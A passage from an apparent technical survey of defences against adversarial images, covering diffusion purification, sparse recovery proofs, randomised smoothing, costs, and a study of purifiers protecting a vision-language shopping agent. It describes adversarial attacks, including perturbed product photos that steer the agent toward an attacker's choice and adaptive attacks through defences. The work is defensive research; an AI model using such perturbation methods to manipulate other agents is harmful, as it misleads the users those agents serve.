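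Wesego and Rooshenas ran DiffBreak's smooth attack on a variant of TARO that adds a learned model of adversarial perturbations. The variant kept 90.1% accuracy, while a version of DiffPure kept 0%. If this result holds up, it is remarkable, because the same kind of attack defeated every system that Kassis and colleagues tried it on. But the test used only 64 images, with accuracy averaged over three trials, and the main results include neither an any-of-ten score nor a majority vote.

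TARO is also difficult to attack correctly. It improves the picture through many small optimisation steps, and Wesego and Rooshenas themselves warn that an attack that does not differentiate through those steps can badly inflate a defence's score. To check one possible source of error, they removed a step that blocks part of the gradient, and accuracy under PGD changed by less than two points. Yet plain TARO did much worse under AutoAttack with full gradients. The variant did better in that test, at 87.5%, but no independent group is yet known to have attacked it with DiffBreak's corrected gradients and repeated purifications.

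## Proofs and tests of recovery from heavy corruption

The measured accuracy of DiffPure fell as researchers improved their attacks, and it may fall again. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every attack within a budget. Proofs about input transformations guarantee either the label, meaning that no allowed change alters the classifier's answer, or the data, meaning that the rebuilt picture stays within some distance of the original. Neither guarantee implies the other, because a rebuilt picture can be very close to the original and still be an adversarial example, and a correct label isn't enough to recover the pixels that an attacker overwrote.

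### A limit on any method

Suppose two clean pictures from different classes differ in $m$ pixels, and an attacker may change any $m/2$ pixels in any way. The attacker can then turn both into the same picture, which takes half of the differing pixels from one and half from the other. Any label the defence gives that picture is wrong for at least one of the two originals. Randomising the defence doesn't help, because its chances of being right for the two originals add up to at most 100%.

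In an example with six black-and-white pixels, the class "long" contains the bar 111111 and the class "short" contains the bars 110000 and 011000. The long bar differs from 110000 in four pixels, so an attacker who can change two pixels can turn either one into 111100, and no defence can always find the right label. If the attacker can change only one pixel, counting bright pixels always gives the right label, since a short bar then has at most three and a long bar at least five.

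Even with one change, however, no defence can always recover the picture, because the two short bars differ in only two pixels and one change can turn either of them into 111000. The count of bright pixels, a non-invertible encoding, still preserves the label here. To guarantee the label, a defence only has to tell apart clean pictures from different classes, whereas guaranteeing the exact picture requires telling apart all clean pictures.

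For real digits, the limit may be low. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* cites earlier work in which changing 25 pixels was enough to change the label people gave to MNIST digits. If both versions count as clean digits, changing at most 13 pixels in each can produce the same image, so a defence could not tell which digit it came from.

### Separating specks from waves

Below this limit, recovery is possible if clean pictures have a structure that the corruption lacks. Bafna and colleagues rely on natural images having only a few large frequency coefficients. Each coefficient represents a wave pattern across the whole picture, while an overwritten pixel affects only one place. A defender who knows roughly how many pixels the attacker changed can therefore try to separate the picture from the corruption, without knowing which pixels changed or by how much.

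Their algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, estimates the picture and the corruption together. Let $y$ be the attacked picture, $F$ the matrix that computes the coefficients, and $H_k$ the operation that keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each round computes

$$\hat{x} \leftarrow H_k\big(F(y - e)\big), \qquad e \leftarrow H_t\big(y - F^{-1}\hat{x}\big),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the current estimate of the coefficients and $e$ is the current estimate of the corruption, which may affect at most $t$ pixels.

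Suppose that a picture has ten pixels, all with brightness 50, and the attacker raises one of them to 250. One coefficient, the average, describes the clean picture, so $k = 1$ and $t = 1$. The average of the attacked picture is 70. Subtracting 70 leaves 180 at the damaged pixel and −20 everywhere else, so the algorithm takes 180 as the corruption and removes it. The damaged pixel is now 70 and the average is 52. The next round gives 50.2, and the error continues to shrink by a factor of ten. (Bafna and colleagues compute both updates from the previous round's values, which takes more rounds but has the same result here.)

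Their theorem covers transforms such as the Fourier and cosine transforms, which preserve lengths and whose entries are all of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a picture of $n$ pixels. Write $\hat{x}_h$ for the $k$ largest coefficients of the clean picture and $\hat{x}_r$ for the rest. If the attacker changes at most $t$ pixels, and $t$ is at most some constant times $n/k$, then after enough rounds

$$\|\hat{x} - \hat{x}_h\|_2 \le C\sqrt{\frac{kt}{n}}\;\|\hat{x}_r\|_2$$

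for a constant $C$. The size of the corruption does not appear on the right. A larger corruption takes more rounds to remove, but the number of rounds grows only with its logarithm. If the clean picture has exactly $k$ non-zero coefficients, recovery is perfect.

The condition on $t$ ensures that no picture built from $k$ waves resembles $t$ isolated specks of corruption. Any $t$ pixels of such a picture hold at most a share $ckt/n$ of its total squared brightness, so when this share is small, the brightness cannot be concentrated in those pixels. The constant $c$ is 1 for the Fourier transform, 2 for the cosine transform of a single row of values and 4 for the two-dimensional cosine transform.

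Bafna and colleagues note that no algorithm can give comparable recovery under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which allows small changes to every pixel. For example, brightening a whole picture by 2 alters a single coefficient, and nothing in the result shows that the extra brightness came from an attacker.

### How much the theorems cover

Dhaliwal and Hambrook noticed that Bafna and colleagues had left the condition on $t$ out of the theorem's statement, although the proof uses it. They also worked out the constants. Their version requires

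$$\frac{27\,ckt}{n} < 1.$$

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so even with $c = 1$ the product $kt$ must be below about 29. Bafna and colleagues used $k = 40$ for MNIST and $k = 35$ for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes. At these values, Dhaliwal and Hambrook's condition doesn't allow even one corrupted pixel. Dhaliwal and Hambrook also prove a version with a looser condition, but its error bound includes at least twice the length of the perturbation, so it no longer protects against arbitrarily large changes.

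Where the condition does hold, the measured errors were far below the bound. In a test with random corruption of one to three values per CIFAR-10 picture and $k = 5$, the average error was 0.27 and the average bound was about 17.6. But five coefficients can describe only a few broad areas of light and dark, so this test provides little evidence about whether a recognisable picture can be recovered.

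Against $\ell_2$ attackers, Dhaliwal and Hambrook use basis pursuit, which finds the coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that fit the input to within the attacker's budget $\eta$. If the clean picture has at most $k$ non-zero coefficients, the recovered coefficients are within $6\eta$ of the true ones. Doing nothing has a better guarantee by this measure, because the attacked picture is already within $\eta$ of the clean one. A second bound, on the sum of absolute errors, is more useful. This error is at most $4\sqrt{k}\,\eta$ with the defence and can be up to $\sqrt{n}\,\eta$ without it, so the defence improves the worst case when $k$ is less than $n/16$.

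### Tests with overwritten pixels

Both teams tested their defences on attacks that change a limited number of pixels. JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, changes the pixels that most raise the classifier's score for a wrong label. The $\ell_0$ version of C&W searches for the smallest set of pixels that fools the classifier, and the one-pixel attack changes just one. Both teams trained the classifiers on pictures compressed to their top $k$ coefficients; Dhaliwal and Hambrook also included the originals. The table gives accuracy before the attack, after it, and after recovery by iterative hard thresholding.

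| Test | Pixels changed | Clean | Attacked | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bafna, MNIST, JSMA | 30 | 98.7% | 41.0% | 86.1% |
| Bafna, MNIST, JSMA | 55 | 98.7% | 31.1% | 77.7% |
| Bafna, Fashion-MNIST, JSMA | 30 | 88.5% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| Bafna, MNIST, C&W | varies | 99.0% | 0% | 72.8% |
| Bafna, Fashion-MNIST, C&W | varies | 87.8% | 0% | 85.7% |
| Dhaliwal, CIFAR-10, one pixel | 1 | 77.4% | 0% | 71.8% |
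| Dhaliwal, CIFAR-10, C&W | 18 on average | 84.9% | 8.7% | 83.0% |
| Dhaliwal, CIFAR-10, JSMA | 34 on average | 84.9% | 2.7% | 63.2% |

Only the one-pixel test is meant to satisfy the theorem. Dhaliwal and Hambrook first enlarged the pictures from 32 by 32 pixels to 125 by 125 to make room for more coefficients. With one damaged value per colour channel and $c = 2$, the condition then allows up to 289 coefficients, and they used 275. With $c = 4$ it would allow only 144. Because 275 is so close to the limit of 289, the bound permits an error about 30 times as large as everything the compression discards. The enlargement also favours the defender, because the attacker changed one pixel of the enlarged picture. If the attacker had changed one pixel of the original, the enlargement would have spread the damage over about 15 pixels.

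Recovery still worked in the other tests, even though they fall well outside the conditions the theorem covers. Dhaliwal and Hambrook suspect this is because the theorem has to hold for every possible picture, while most pictures are easier than the worst case. In the C&W tests, Bafna and colleagues also gave the algorithm the exact number of changed pixels for each picture, which a real defender wouldn't know.

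A printed patch is a more extreme case. Bafna and colleagues placed a circular patch, designed to make classifiers output "toaster", on 700 ImageNet photographs. The patch was about 80 pixels across and covered roughly 5,000 of each photograph's 50,000 pixels, far more than their first algorithm can handle. Because the damage was all in one place, they modified the algorithm to move a square window across the picture, treat everything inside it as possible damage, and choose the position for which the remaining picture is simplest in frequency terms.

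The patch reduced a standard ResNet-50 network's accuracy from 76.4% to 12.0%, and the network classified 85.7% of the pictures as "toaster". Recovery raised accuracy to 59.7% and reduced the share classified as "toaster" to 4.7%. Much of the difficulty is in finding the patch, and an attacker who spread the same number of changes over the picture would evade this method.

The rebuilt pictures are readable. Judging from sample pictures, Dhaliwal and Hambrook describe them as high quality even for attacks well beyond those the theorems cover. At best, the algorithm returns the compressed version of the original, so a digit rebuilt from 40 of its 784 coefficients keeps its shape but loses sharp edges and fine detail.

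### Choosing a recovery method automatically

Dhaliwal and Hambrook use a different algorithm for each kind of budget, so the defender has to guess which kind of attack to expect. Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav (2021), in *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images*, try to infer the kind of attack from the picture. Their algorithm repeatedly picks one of four recovery methods, rebuilds the picture and subtracts the result from the input. If the difference fits the attack that method is meant for, such as a few large changes for an $\ell_0$ attack, the algorithm becomes more likely to pick that method again.

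Against JSMA, this raised accuracy from 0% to 94.9% on MNIST with a budget of 20 pixels, and from 12.4% to 71.6% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 35. The improvement over Dhaliwal and Hambrook's defence on MNIST is probably closer to 5 points than to the 39 implied by Gupta and colleagues' comparison. They compare their result with 55.9%, but that figure is for basis pursuit against a different attack, C&W. Against JSMA with 17 changed pixels on average, Dhaliwal and Hambrook report 90.1% with iterative hard thresholding.

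Bafna and colleagues assume that the attacker changes a few pixels, whereas Gupta and colleagues assume a few frequency coefficients. This difference changes the mathematics more than the results suggest. Under the second assumption, the image and the corruption are both sparse in the frequency domain, and the defence receives only their sum. If an attacker changes a coefficient from 5 to 9, the defence has no way to tell that the 9 is false. Gupta and colleagues' error bound therefore grows with the size of the changes, and the defence loses the protection against arbitrarily large corruption that made sparse recovery attractive. They test this case with JSMA, but JSMA changes pixels, and changing even one pixel usually alters nearly every coefficient.

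### An attack through the recovery algorithm

All these accuracies come from attacks on the classifier without the recovery step. Bafna and colleagues thought an adaptive attack would be difficult because they considered their defence non-differentiable. The later teams also expected their defences to be hard to reverse-engineer.

This was wrong for Bafna and colleagues' defence. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the recovery algorithm in software that computes gradients automatically and found that every step already had a usable gradient. They ran the $\ell_0$ version of C&W on the recovery algorithm and classifier together. On MNIST, the median successful attack changed 14.8 pixels, almost the same as the 15 reported for a network with no defence.

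This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover even one corrupted pixel at the value of $k$ in that test. It does mean that the good results outside the theorem's range depended on attackers who ignored the defence. Bafna and colleagues had suggested starting the algorithm from random values to make it less predictable. But within the theorem's range, the starting point matters less with every round, so this would add little lasting randomness.

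### Guaranteeing the label by a vote

Randomised smoothing, the vote over many noisy copies of the input that Lucas and colleagues tested, guarantees the label without recovering the picture. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in each copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that if the correct label wins a share $p$ of the votes, and $p$ is more than one half, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

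$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so $R$ is about 0.64.

The proof considers the classifier that would be worst for the defender. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\|\delta\|_2$, and all the defender knows is that the classifier was right on a share $p$ of the old cloud. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst classifier consistent with this has a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that classifier, the share of correct votes in the new cloud is

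$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 could reduce the correct share from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority, and one of length 0.64 could reduce it to 50%. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier's structure or the attacker's knowledge, so it also holds against adaptive attacks. No larger radius can be guaranteed if the defender knows only $p$.

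The defender can't compute $p$ exactly and has to estimate it by sampling, which limits the radius. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the right label, a defender who accepts a 0.1% chance of error can conclude only that $p$ is at least 99.93%. The largest radius is then about $3.2\sigma$. More noise raises this limit but also makes the copies harder to classify.

The radii are small compared with the attacks in the earlier tests. Cohen and colleagues explain that a radius of 1 allows one pixel to change by 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. On ImageNet, a radius of 0.5 covers changing every colour value by only about a third of a brightness step, whereas the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget allows four steps.

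### Denoising the copies first

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such pictures. An alternative is to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, do this with a ready-made diffusion model and classifier. They choose the point in the diffusion model's schedule where the noise matches $\sigma$, similar to the choice of $t^*$ in DiffPure, but run the model only once to estimate the clean picture. The guarantee of Cohen and colleagues still applies, because their theorem allows any classifier, including one that begins with a denoiser.

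The table compares the two methods on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the system labels correctly with at least the stated guaranteed radius.

| $\ell_2$ radius | Cohen, clean | Cohen, certified | Carlini, clean | Carlini, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 82.8% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 60.0% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 60.0% | 13.1% |

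The 71.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 14 points above the best earlier result by any method. At a radius of 3.0, the diffusion approach did worse than the best earlier result, which was 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suggest that at high noise levels the diffusion model sometimes fills in features of the wrong class.

Part of the improvement comes from a much better classifier, trained on more data. The CIFAR-10 experiments help to separate this effect from that of denoising. At a radius of 0.5, denoising with a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 gave 55.7% certified accuracy, compared with up to 60.4% for noise-trained classifiers using the same data. Pretraining the classifier on a larger dataset raised the denoising result to 63.0%, and fine-tuning the CIFAR-only classifier on denoised images raised it to 63.8%. So denoising helps most when the classifier is pretrained on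 more data or fine-tuned on the denoiser's output.

Certification takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture and report a time of 1.5 seconds per copy on an A100 GPU. At that rate, certifying one picture takes a little over four hours. An ordinary prediction without a certificate can use far fewer copies.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

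Several newer methods modify the denoising. A denoiser can misestimate the noise in a picture and produce an image unlike those the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) corrects for this and reports the best certified accuracy among methods of this type. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the picture itself to guide the denoising. On ImageNet, one version of this method beat the method of Carlini and colleagues in clean and robust accuracy at noise levels of 1.5 and 2.0, higher than in the original tests.

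Other methods avoid the vote by using a known limit on how fast the network's scores can change as the input moves. A network with such a limit is called Lipschitz. If the gap between the top two scores is $M$ and can shrink by at most $L$ per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than $M/L$ can change the label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review, points out that most standard networks are Lipschitz, but ordinary training leaves the value of the limit unknown. If the designer builds in a known limit, one run of the network gives both the label and a certificate with no sampling error.

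Networks of this kind used to be too small to do well on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8 points over earlier Lipschitz networks. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) derives certificates from the internal codes of a pretrained network and reports ImageNet results competitive with the best earlier methods, at 9 to 12 times the speed of leading diffusion-based ones.

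None of these ImageNet certificates covers heavy corruption. Turning 30 greyscale pixels from black to white gives a perturbation of length $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5, well beyond the largest radius in the table. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (2025) addresses attacks that change only a few pixels. These are hard to certify against because there are so many cases, with about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels from a Fashion-MNIST picture. On small networks, the method checked whether changing four or five pixels on Fashion-MNIST, or three on CIFAR-10, could change the label. It took less than half as long as an earlier verifier for most of the Fashion-MNIST pictures, but one picture exceeded the time limit at five pixels.

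### What has to be restored

When an attacker overwrites many pixels, an encoding needs to preserve only enough to identify the class, like the count of bright pixels in the six-pixel example. But discarding information isn't enough. Bafna and colleagues point out that one pixel with an extreme value can disturb all of a picture's largest cosine coefficients, so an encoder that keeps those coefficients also keeps the damage. The useful step is estimating the damage and subtracting it. Their theorem is about the recovered coefficients, so turning them back into pixels makes the result readable but adds nothing to the guarantee. Similarly, the denoiser in smoothing may improve accuracy but isn't part of the proof.

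A reconstruction also has to supply the missing content, and it can get this wrong. Sparse recovery fills gaps by continuing the main wave patterns, and it treats isolated specks as damage. It may therefore remove a real bright spot from an X-ray if the spot is small, just as it removes an attacked pixel.

A diffusion model uses what it learned from its training pictures to supply detail that could not be inferred from wave patterns. Carlini and colleagues compared a single denoising step with the full sequence of steps on ImageNet pictures with strong noise ($\sigma = 1$). The single step gave blurry pictures that were mostly faithful to the originals. The full sequence gave sharper, more realistic pictures, but some showed something different from the original, and the classifier recognised the sharper pictures less often than the blurry ones.

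The fresh random noise at each step may be responsible. On CIFAR-10 at the same noise level, a multi-step method that adds no noise did better than a single step, with 53.8% of pictures classified correctly compared with 35.8%. The gap was much smaller for a classifier that was more accurate on denoised pictures, which scored 54.0% with the multi-step method and 50.8% with a single step. Even with the multi-step method, the classifiers got nearly half of the rebuilt pictures wrong, although none had been attacked.

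## Measurements of storage, computing cost and legibility

The choice between encoding and reconstruction also depends on storage, running time and whether a person can check the result.

### Bytes per picture

An uncompressed colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes 150,528 bytes, at one byte (8 bits) per value. Rounding each value to 3 bits reduces this to 56,448 bytes if the software packs the bits together instead of giving each value its own byte. Thermometer encoding with 16 levels turns each value into 16 one-bit digits, which doubles the original size to 301,056 bytes. However, only 16 different strings can occur, so an operator can store the level number in 4 bits, or 75,264 bytes per picture, and expand it when the classifier runs.

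The size of a JPEG file varies with the image, because a clear sky needs fewer non-zero coefficients than a lawn. A file that averaged one bit per pixel would take 6,272 bytes, a twenty-fourth of the original. For the MNIST encoders, the storage saving depends on the number format. A digit image takes 784 bytes at one byte per pixel, while a code of 100 numbers takes 400 bytes at four bytes per number and 800 at eight.

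The defence itself also takes up space. JPEG needs only small tables of step sizes. The quilting database of Guo and colleagues contains a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels, each with 75 colour values, so it takes about 75 MB at one byte per value. For ImageNet, Nie and colleagues used OpenAI's guided-diffusion model for 256-by-256 pictures, which has roughly 550 million weights and takes about 2.2 GB at four bytes per weight. A device needs only one copy of the defence, however many inputs it processes, so this storage matters more in a camera than in a data centre.

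Quilting could also save a good deal of space, because a picture can be stored as a list of patch numbers. A number between one and a million fits in 20 bits, so the 2,025 patches needed to cover a picture without overlap would take about 5 KB. Real quilting overlaps its patches and needs more of them.

### What to keep

An encoding saves storage only if the operator deletes the original. That decision also limits what anyone can do with the data later.

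| Stored data | Review by a person | New classifier | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | Possible with a 3-bit picture, not with a list of 30 learned numbers | Has to accept the same code | Cannot use the discarded detail |
| Reconstruction only | Shows what the classifier received, not what the sender submitted | Any image classifier | Has to start from the old defence's output, including its mistakes |
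| Original | Shows what the sender submitted | Any | Any |

The original is also the best evidence of an attack, since a successful defence removes the perturbation from every other version. If the defence has no random steps, the operator can recompute its output from the original. A random purifier may give a different picture on each run, so a reviewer who wants to know what the classifier received needs either the purified picture or the random numbers used to make it. Storing the original with a 3-bit copy takes 206,976 bytes, more than the original alone.

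### Seconds per picture

*Shield* (2018) proposes a defence that compresses different regions of a picture at randomly chosen JPEG qualities and combines the votes of four classifiers. It also timed ordinary JPEG compression on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, which took at most 107 seconds on a desktop processor, or about 2 milliseconds per picture. Total variation denoising, which is similar to the method Guo and colleagues used, took at least 22 times as long.

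Diffusion purifiers are far slower, even on graphics processors (GPUs). Nie and colleagues measured 0.062 seconds for an undefended ResNet-50 and 17.14 seconds with DiffPure at $t^* = 0.15$, 276 times as long. The time grows in proportion to $t^*$, so adding more noise to hide a perturbation makes purification slower. *ZeroPur* (2024) describes a purifier that uses no diffusion model and handles about two ImageNet images per second.

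| Defence on ImageNet | Hardware | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Desktop processor | 0.002 |
| Total variation denoising | Desktop processor | About 0.05 or more |
| ZeroPur | RTX A6000 GPU | 0.5 |
| NADD, 10 steps | Not stated | 1.2 |
| NADD, 200 steps | Not stated | 24.7 |
| DiffPure, $t^* = 0.15$ | V100 GPU | 17.1 |
| Diffusion purifier, one copy | A100 GPU | About 7 |
| Diffusion purifier, eight copies | A100 GPU | About 25 |
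| MimicDiffusion | RTX 4090 GPU | 156 |

NADD's designers reported the NADD times, Kassis and colleagues reported the two A100 times, and *ZeroPur* quotes the MimicDiffusion time from that method's designers. The hardware varies too much to rank the methods precisely, but diffusion takes several thousand times as long as JPEG. At 17 seconds per picture, one GPU handles about 5,000 pictures a day.

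The time needed for majority voting grows more slowly than the number of copies, because a GPU can purify several copies at once. On CIFAR-10, Kassis and colleagues measured 5.29 seconds for one copy, 6.54 for ten and 26.53 for 128. On ImageNet, eight copies already filled the GPU's 40 GB of memory and took more than three times as long as one.

Slow purifiers also take a long time to test. Kassis and colleagues needed about 75 seconds for a single attack step on ImageNet with eight copies, so a 100-step attack on one picture can take two hours.

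Guo and colleagues give no running time for quilting, but the amount of computation can be estimated. Comparing 2,025 parts of a picture with a million patches of 75 values each takes about 150 billion subtractions, while ResNet-50 needs roughly 4 billion multiplications to classify the picture. A search index would avoid most of the comparisons, so the actual amount depends heavily on the software. Crop averaging runs the classifier 30 times per picture.

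### Retraining the classifier

Thermometer codes and the short codes for MNIST digits need a classifier trained on them, because an ordinary image network can't accept them as input. Scrambling with a secret key also requires retraining.

Rounding, JPEG, total variation minimisation and quilting all return pictures, so retraining the classifier is optional. Retraining matters more for quilting than for JPEG, which damages clean pictures much less. In *Shield*, JPEG compression without retraining reduced accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures from 75.6% to 74.2% at quality 80 and to 67.7% at quality 20.

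*Shield* also retrained the network separately for eight JPEG qualities, using twelve GPUs. When each of the eight networks voted on all eight compressed versions of a picture, which took 64 classifications, accuracy was 73.9% on clean pictures and 60.1% under FGSM with a budget of 4 brightness steps. The final design used four votes and scored 72.1% and 59.3%. Sixteen times as many classifications therefore gained less than two percentage points in either test. The attackers did not have the retrained weights, so these results are better evidence about the computation voting requires than about the system's security.

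Diffusion purifiers do not change the classifier, but they need a generative model that suits the data. Nie and colleagues used a different model for each of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and celebrity portraits. An operator whose images are unusual may have to train or adapt the purifier, which can be harder than retraining a classifier.

### Purifiers on full-size web pages

Most tests of purifiers use small pictures of one object. An AI agent that shops or processes documents receives much larger images, in which a few letters or one product photo may determine its actions. Lin, Guo and colleagues tested purifiers on such images in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026). Their agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model that takes both images and text as input.

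The agent had two tasks. In the web shop, it looked for a named product on a 960-by-540-pixel page and chose one of five cards, each with a photo, a product number, a price and a rating. In TextVQA, a collection of photographs containing signs, labels and other writing, it answered a question about one of them.

In the shop, the attacker altered the photo on one wrong card by up to 64/255 to make the agent choose that card. People can see a change of that size, but two annotators still recognised the products as reliably as in clean photos. The attacker optimised some of the attacks to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, because websites often process the pictures that sellers upload. The unaware attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence.

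The main purifier was Divide-and-Conquer (DC), which adds more noise where the model's attention is concentrated and less elsewhere. Lin and colleagues shortened its denoising from 200 steps to 4 to make DC-4. A variant, DC-4+, adds more noise outside the area of attention. SSNI estimates a suitable noise level from the input, and DiffCAP raises the noise until a stopping rule based on the picture's features is met. A simpler purifier used the same noise level everywhere. All of these purifiers worked on overlapping tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, so the page kept its full resolution.

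For a fair comparison, Lin and colleagues chose settings for JPEG, rounding and additive noise that matched DC-4 in accuracy lost on clean pages. Without a defence, the agent chose correctly on 93% of clean pages, and the attacks made it choose the attacker's card on 43 of 60 pages. The table gives the accuracy lost on clean pages, in percentage points, and the accuracy under attack. The noise in the second row has a standard deviation of 16/255, twice that of the matched setting.

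| Defence | Lost on clean pages | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4+ | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Same noise level everywhere | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| SSNI (20 attacked pages) | 2.5 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP (20 attacked pages) | 1.0 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

JPEG had looked much more effective against MissClick's perturbations for screenshots, but those had not been optimised to survive compression. The perturbations in this test were optimised to survive it, and JPEG was weak against them even when the attacker did not know that the defence used JPEG.

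DC-4 did far better in both tests, but its 57.5% is an upper limit on its robustness. The adaptive attack ran for only 60 steps, with two noise draws per step. In a check on only 20 pages, Lin and colleagues extended one form of the attack to 180 steps and added a restart. Accuracy fell by a further 15 points for the purifier with one noise level and by a further 2.5 points for DC-4.

Estimating where or how strongly to purify helped little. DC-4 scored 84.2% against the unaware attacker without its attention map and 87.5% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. A fixed noise level that reduced clean accuracy as much as SSNI did was 18 points more robust, because SSNI's estimate barely rose on the attacked photos.

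The shop test is a weak measure of whether small text stays legible, because the agent chose by the photos. When the researchers blanked out the photo of the requested product, accuracy fell to 21%, about the same as guessing among five cards. TextVQA is a better test of legibility.

Resolution mattered most for keeping text legible. DC's original software first shrinks every picture to 256 by 256 pixels, which would reduce a letter 7 pixels wide on a 960-pixel page to less than 2 pixels. At that size, the four-step purifier lowered accuracy on clean TextVQA photographs by 35.7 points. At full resolution, accuracy fell by 4.0 points when the agent took a vote over 20 purified copies, and by 10.8 points with a typical single copy. One copy took 1.41 seconds to make, so making 20 in sequence would take about 28 seconds. The original 200-step loop took 63.7 seconds per copy and preserved the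 text no better.

Under attacks of up to 8/255 made without knowledge of the defence, the agent scored 87.6% on 126 photographs with DC-4, 57.1% with JPEG at quality 20 and 22.8% with no defence. Lin and colleagues ran their adaptive attack only in the shop, so they did not test how well purified text withstands an attacker who knows the purifier.

In the experiments, the agent, the attacker and the purifier all depended on the same small part of the image. An attack confined to the strokes of the letters succeeded on 64% of photographs, compared with 5% for an attack on an equal area without text. In the shop, purifying only the product photos reduced clean accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page. A defender therefore can't avoid this loss by leaving the background unpurified.

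### Legible pictures that are wrong

A picture is legible if a person can read it, and faithful if it still shows what the original showed. Purifiers are good at producing legible pictures because diffusion models learn to make pictures look natural. This can make a loss of fidelity harder to notice. For example, a sharp number plate with a wrong digit looks more reliable than a blurred one.

*Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) shows an aeroplane that lost a wing and a cat whose ears changed after purification by the reverse diffusion process alone. These are individual pictures, so they don't show how often such changes happen. The paper also reports that DiffPure sometimes alters the meaning of a picture. As a remedy, it proposes using the classifier's confidence to guide each denoising step, which makes purification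 slower still.

Nie and colleagues' tests on portraits give a rough indication of how legible images remain after purification. The task was to tell whether the person was smiling. Raising DiffPure's $t^*$ from 0.4 to 0.5 reduced accuracy on unattacked portraits from 89.8% to 87.6% but increased robust accuracy from 55.7% to 59.1%. Two purifiers based on other generative models kept accuracy on unattacked portraits at about 93.5%, but gave almost no protection against attacks.

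Classification accuracy can miss damage of this kind. A picture of an aeroplane with a missing wing still counts as correct if the classifier labels it "aeroplane". Nie and colleagues also tried an attack that ignored the classifier and pushed the purified picture as far as possible from the input. The classifier still labelled 85.0% of these CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 75.9% when the attack targeted the whole system, but the 85.0% doesn't measure how much the pictures had changed.

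Legibility matters a great deal in medicine, where a diagnosis may depend on a small detail. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) cites earlier work that used DiffPure to protect a classifier of metastatic tissue. Even high classifier accuracy would not show that a pathologist could trust the purified slides, since the classifier may rely on different features than a pathologist does.

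Learned image compression, which like ComDefend uses one network to encode a picture and another to decode it, shows how far a readable output can depart from its input. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Control Your View*, made small changes to a picture so that the decoder produced a completely different one of the attacker's choosing. If $f$ is the encoder and decoder together, $x$ the original and $x_{\text{target}}$ the picture that the attacker wants, the attack solves

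$$\min_{\delta}\; \|f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{target}}\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

Ordinary PGD fails at this on large photographs. A good codec returns nearly what it receives, so the gradient points from the original towards the target. PGD adds a faint copy of the target to the original, reaches the budget and stalls. To succeed, an attacker must find one of the rare regions where the codec greatly enlarges small changes. Liang and colleagues use large steps to reach such a region, then smaller ones to stay inside it, and repeat the cycle. With this schedule, the attack worked reliably on photographs of 768 by 512 pixels, whereas earlier work had succeeded only on 28-by-28 digits. One of their illustrations uses a budget of 0.08, or about 20 brightness steps.

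The attacker needs to know the codec, which is realistic because codecs are usually public standards. The experiment shows that a network trained to reproduce its input can fail to do so for inputs that look ordinary. An operator who had stored only the code would then have a clear picture of the wrong thing and no original to compare it with. Comparing each decoded file with the original before deleting the original would catch a substitution this large. The experiment concerns compression rather than purification, so it doesn't show that an attacker could make DiffPure output any chosen picture.

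Simple encodings have the advantage that they change an image too little to turn one scene into another, although their outputs may look worse than a purified picture. Rounding to 3 bits never moves a value by more than about 18 of the 255 brightness steps, whatever the attacker does. JPEG moves each cosine coefficient by at most half its quantization step, apart from small errors elsewhere in the process.

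### Purifying only suspicious recordings

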